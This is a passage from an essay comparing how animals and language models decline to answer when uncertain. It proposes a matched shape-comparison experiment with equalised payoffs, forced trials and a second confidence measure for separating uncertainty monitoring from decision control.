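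Models also don't need much of the training that animals do, because a single sentence can tell them the penalty for a wrong answer, which a monkey may need thousands of trials to learn. So if a capable model keeps answering after reading that an error loses ten points, it is hard to argue that it hasn't had the chance to learn what abstaining is for. That explanation is still plausible for a small model, which may not have understood the sentence.

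Animals and models both bring habits from earlier training to a test. The capuchins in one of the tube studies had practised searching before their test, and post-training may have rewarded a model for guessing on thousands of questions before anyone tests whether it abstains. Researchers usually know an animal's laboratory history fairly well, but outside researchers often know little about how a company trained its model.

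One remedy is to test models on facts that nobody has written about. Researchers could invent a few thousand facts about imaginary people, train a model on some of them once and on others many times, and leave the rest out. The model then could not learn from human text which facts are difficult. The omitted facts would correspond to Hampton's trials without a sample, and a model that monitors its memory should decline questions about them much more often than questions about the facts it was trained on.

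### What animal and model studies share

The comparison can still be useful despite these problems. Researchers in both fields now use many of the same designs, as the experiments by Voudouris and colleagues and by Ackerman show. When the payoffs are known, we can calculate when an animal or a model should decline a trial.

Both fields have also had to separate monitoring from control, because a subject that keeps answering may lack information about its own uncertainty or may be willing to guess. To help distinguish these, researchers have deactivated parts of the frontal cortex in macaques and trained probes on the activations of language models.

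Models can be used to test explanations in ways that animals can't, because researchers can change a model's size while keeping its training the same, or change the reward while keeping the size the same. If a small model answered everything when it had two options but began to decline when it had six, as some capuchins did, researchers could check whether its internal signal of uncertainty was weak or its decision rule favored answering despite uncertainty. This would show whether each explanation can produce the pattern, which has so far been argued only with hypothetical monkeys, though it wouldn't show which explanation is true of capuchins.

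Animal researchers introduced forced trials, separate scores for each delay, trials with no sample, and choices made before the test to rule out simpler explanations of earlier results. Studies of abstention in models would often be more convincing if they used these controls.

### A matched experiment

The comparison between species and model sizes would be much fairer if the animals and models did the same task. One candidate is finding the largest of several shapes, which macaques and capuchins have already done with six shapes. Pigeons could peck at the shapes on a touchscreen, and vision-language models could receive the same images. The displays would be new and random, so no existing text could describe any particular one.

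Each subject would do the task with two shapes and with six, so the chance level would be 50% in the first version and about 17% in the second. The experimenters would adjust the difficulty until every subject was right on about 75% of forced trials in both versions, because a subject that makes fewer mistakes may also make subtler ones. On a few trials the shapes would be identical and the computer would pick the "right" one at random, so every subject would have to guess.

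Payoffs need the most care when comparing animals with models. Suppose a correct answer earned six pellets or points, declining earned four, and a wrong answer earned none. A language model counting points would do better by answering whenever its chance of being correct was above two thirds. For an animal that values extra pellets as little as the rats in Jozefowiez and colleagues' model did, that threshold would be 83%, so the same payoffs would give the animal more reason to decline.

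Making every reward a single pellet avoids this. A correct answer would always earn one pellet, a wrong answer would earn none, and declining would earn one with a fixed probability s. If a pellet is worth v to the subject and the subject's chance of being right is p, answering is worth pv on average and declining is worth sv. The subject should answer whenever p is above s, however much it likes pellets. Every outcome would take the same time, so impatience wouldn't matter either. A model would earn points under the same rule.

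The value of s would change between blocks of trials. This is what a subject should do when it can only guess:

| | Declining pays one time in three | Declining pays two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| Two shapes | Answer | Decline |
| Six shapes | Decline | Decline |

A subject that generally preferred declining, or answering, wouldn't produce this pattern. The subjects would also need a check like the one Sutton and Shettleworth gave their pigeons, in which the subject chooses between two options with known odds and has no shapes to compare. We can't learn much about monitoring from a subject that fails this check.

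To reduce response competition, the shapes would disappear before the subject chose whether to answer. Models would make this choice in a separate step, as in one of Ackerman's versions. On a third of the trials, the subject would have to answer. The main score would be the chosen-forced advantage, which is how much more accurate the subject is on trials it chose to answer than on forced trials, at each level of difficulty. A subject that only avoids displays with similar shapes would gain much less by this measure.

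The models should come from one family, with the same training data and post-training at every size. Each size should include several models trained from different random starting points, because testing one model at each of four sizes would in some ways be like studying four species with one animal each.

Finally, the experiment would measure each subject's confidence in a second, less demanding way. For the animals, this could be how long they wait for a reward after answering, and for the models, the probability of the chosen answer. Comparing the two measures could then test the analogy. If capuchins and pigeons differ from macaques in the way small models differ from large ones, the second measure should reveal more ability that the first one missed in capuchins and pigeons than in macaques, and more in small models than in large ones.

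If capuchins' waiting times separated right answers from wrong ones as well as macaques' did, but the capuchins still chose poorly which trials to decline, their difficulty would be in using the uncertainty signal. We could then ask whether the small models had the same difficulty. If the capuchins' waiting times also separated the answers poorly, the signal would probably be weak. Either way, a final round with a new task and no further training would show which animals and models had learned more than how to respond to these particular shapes.
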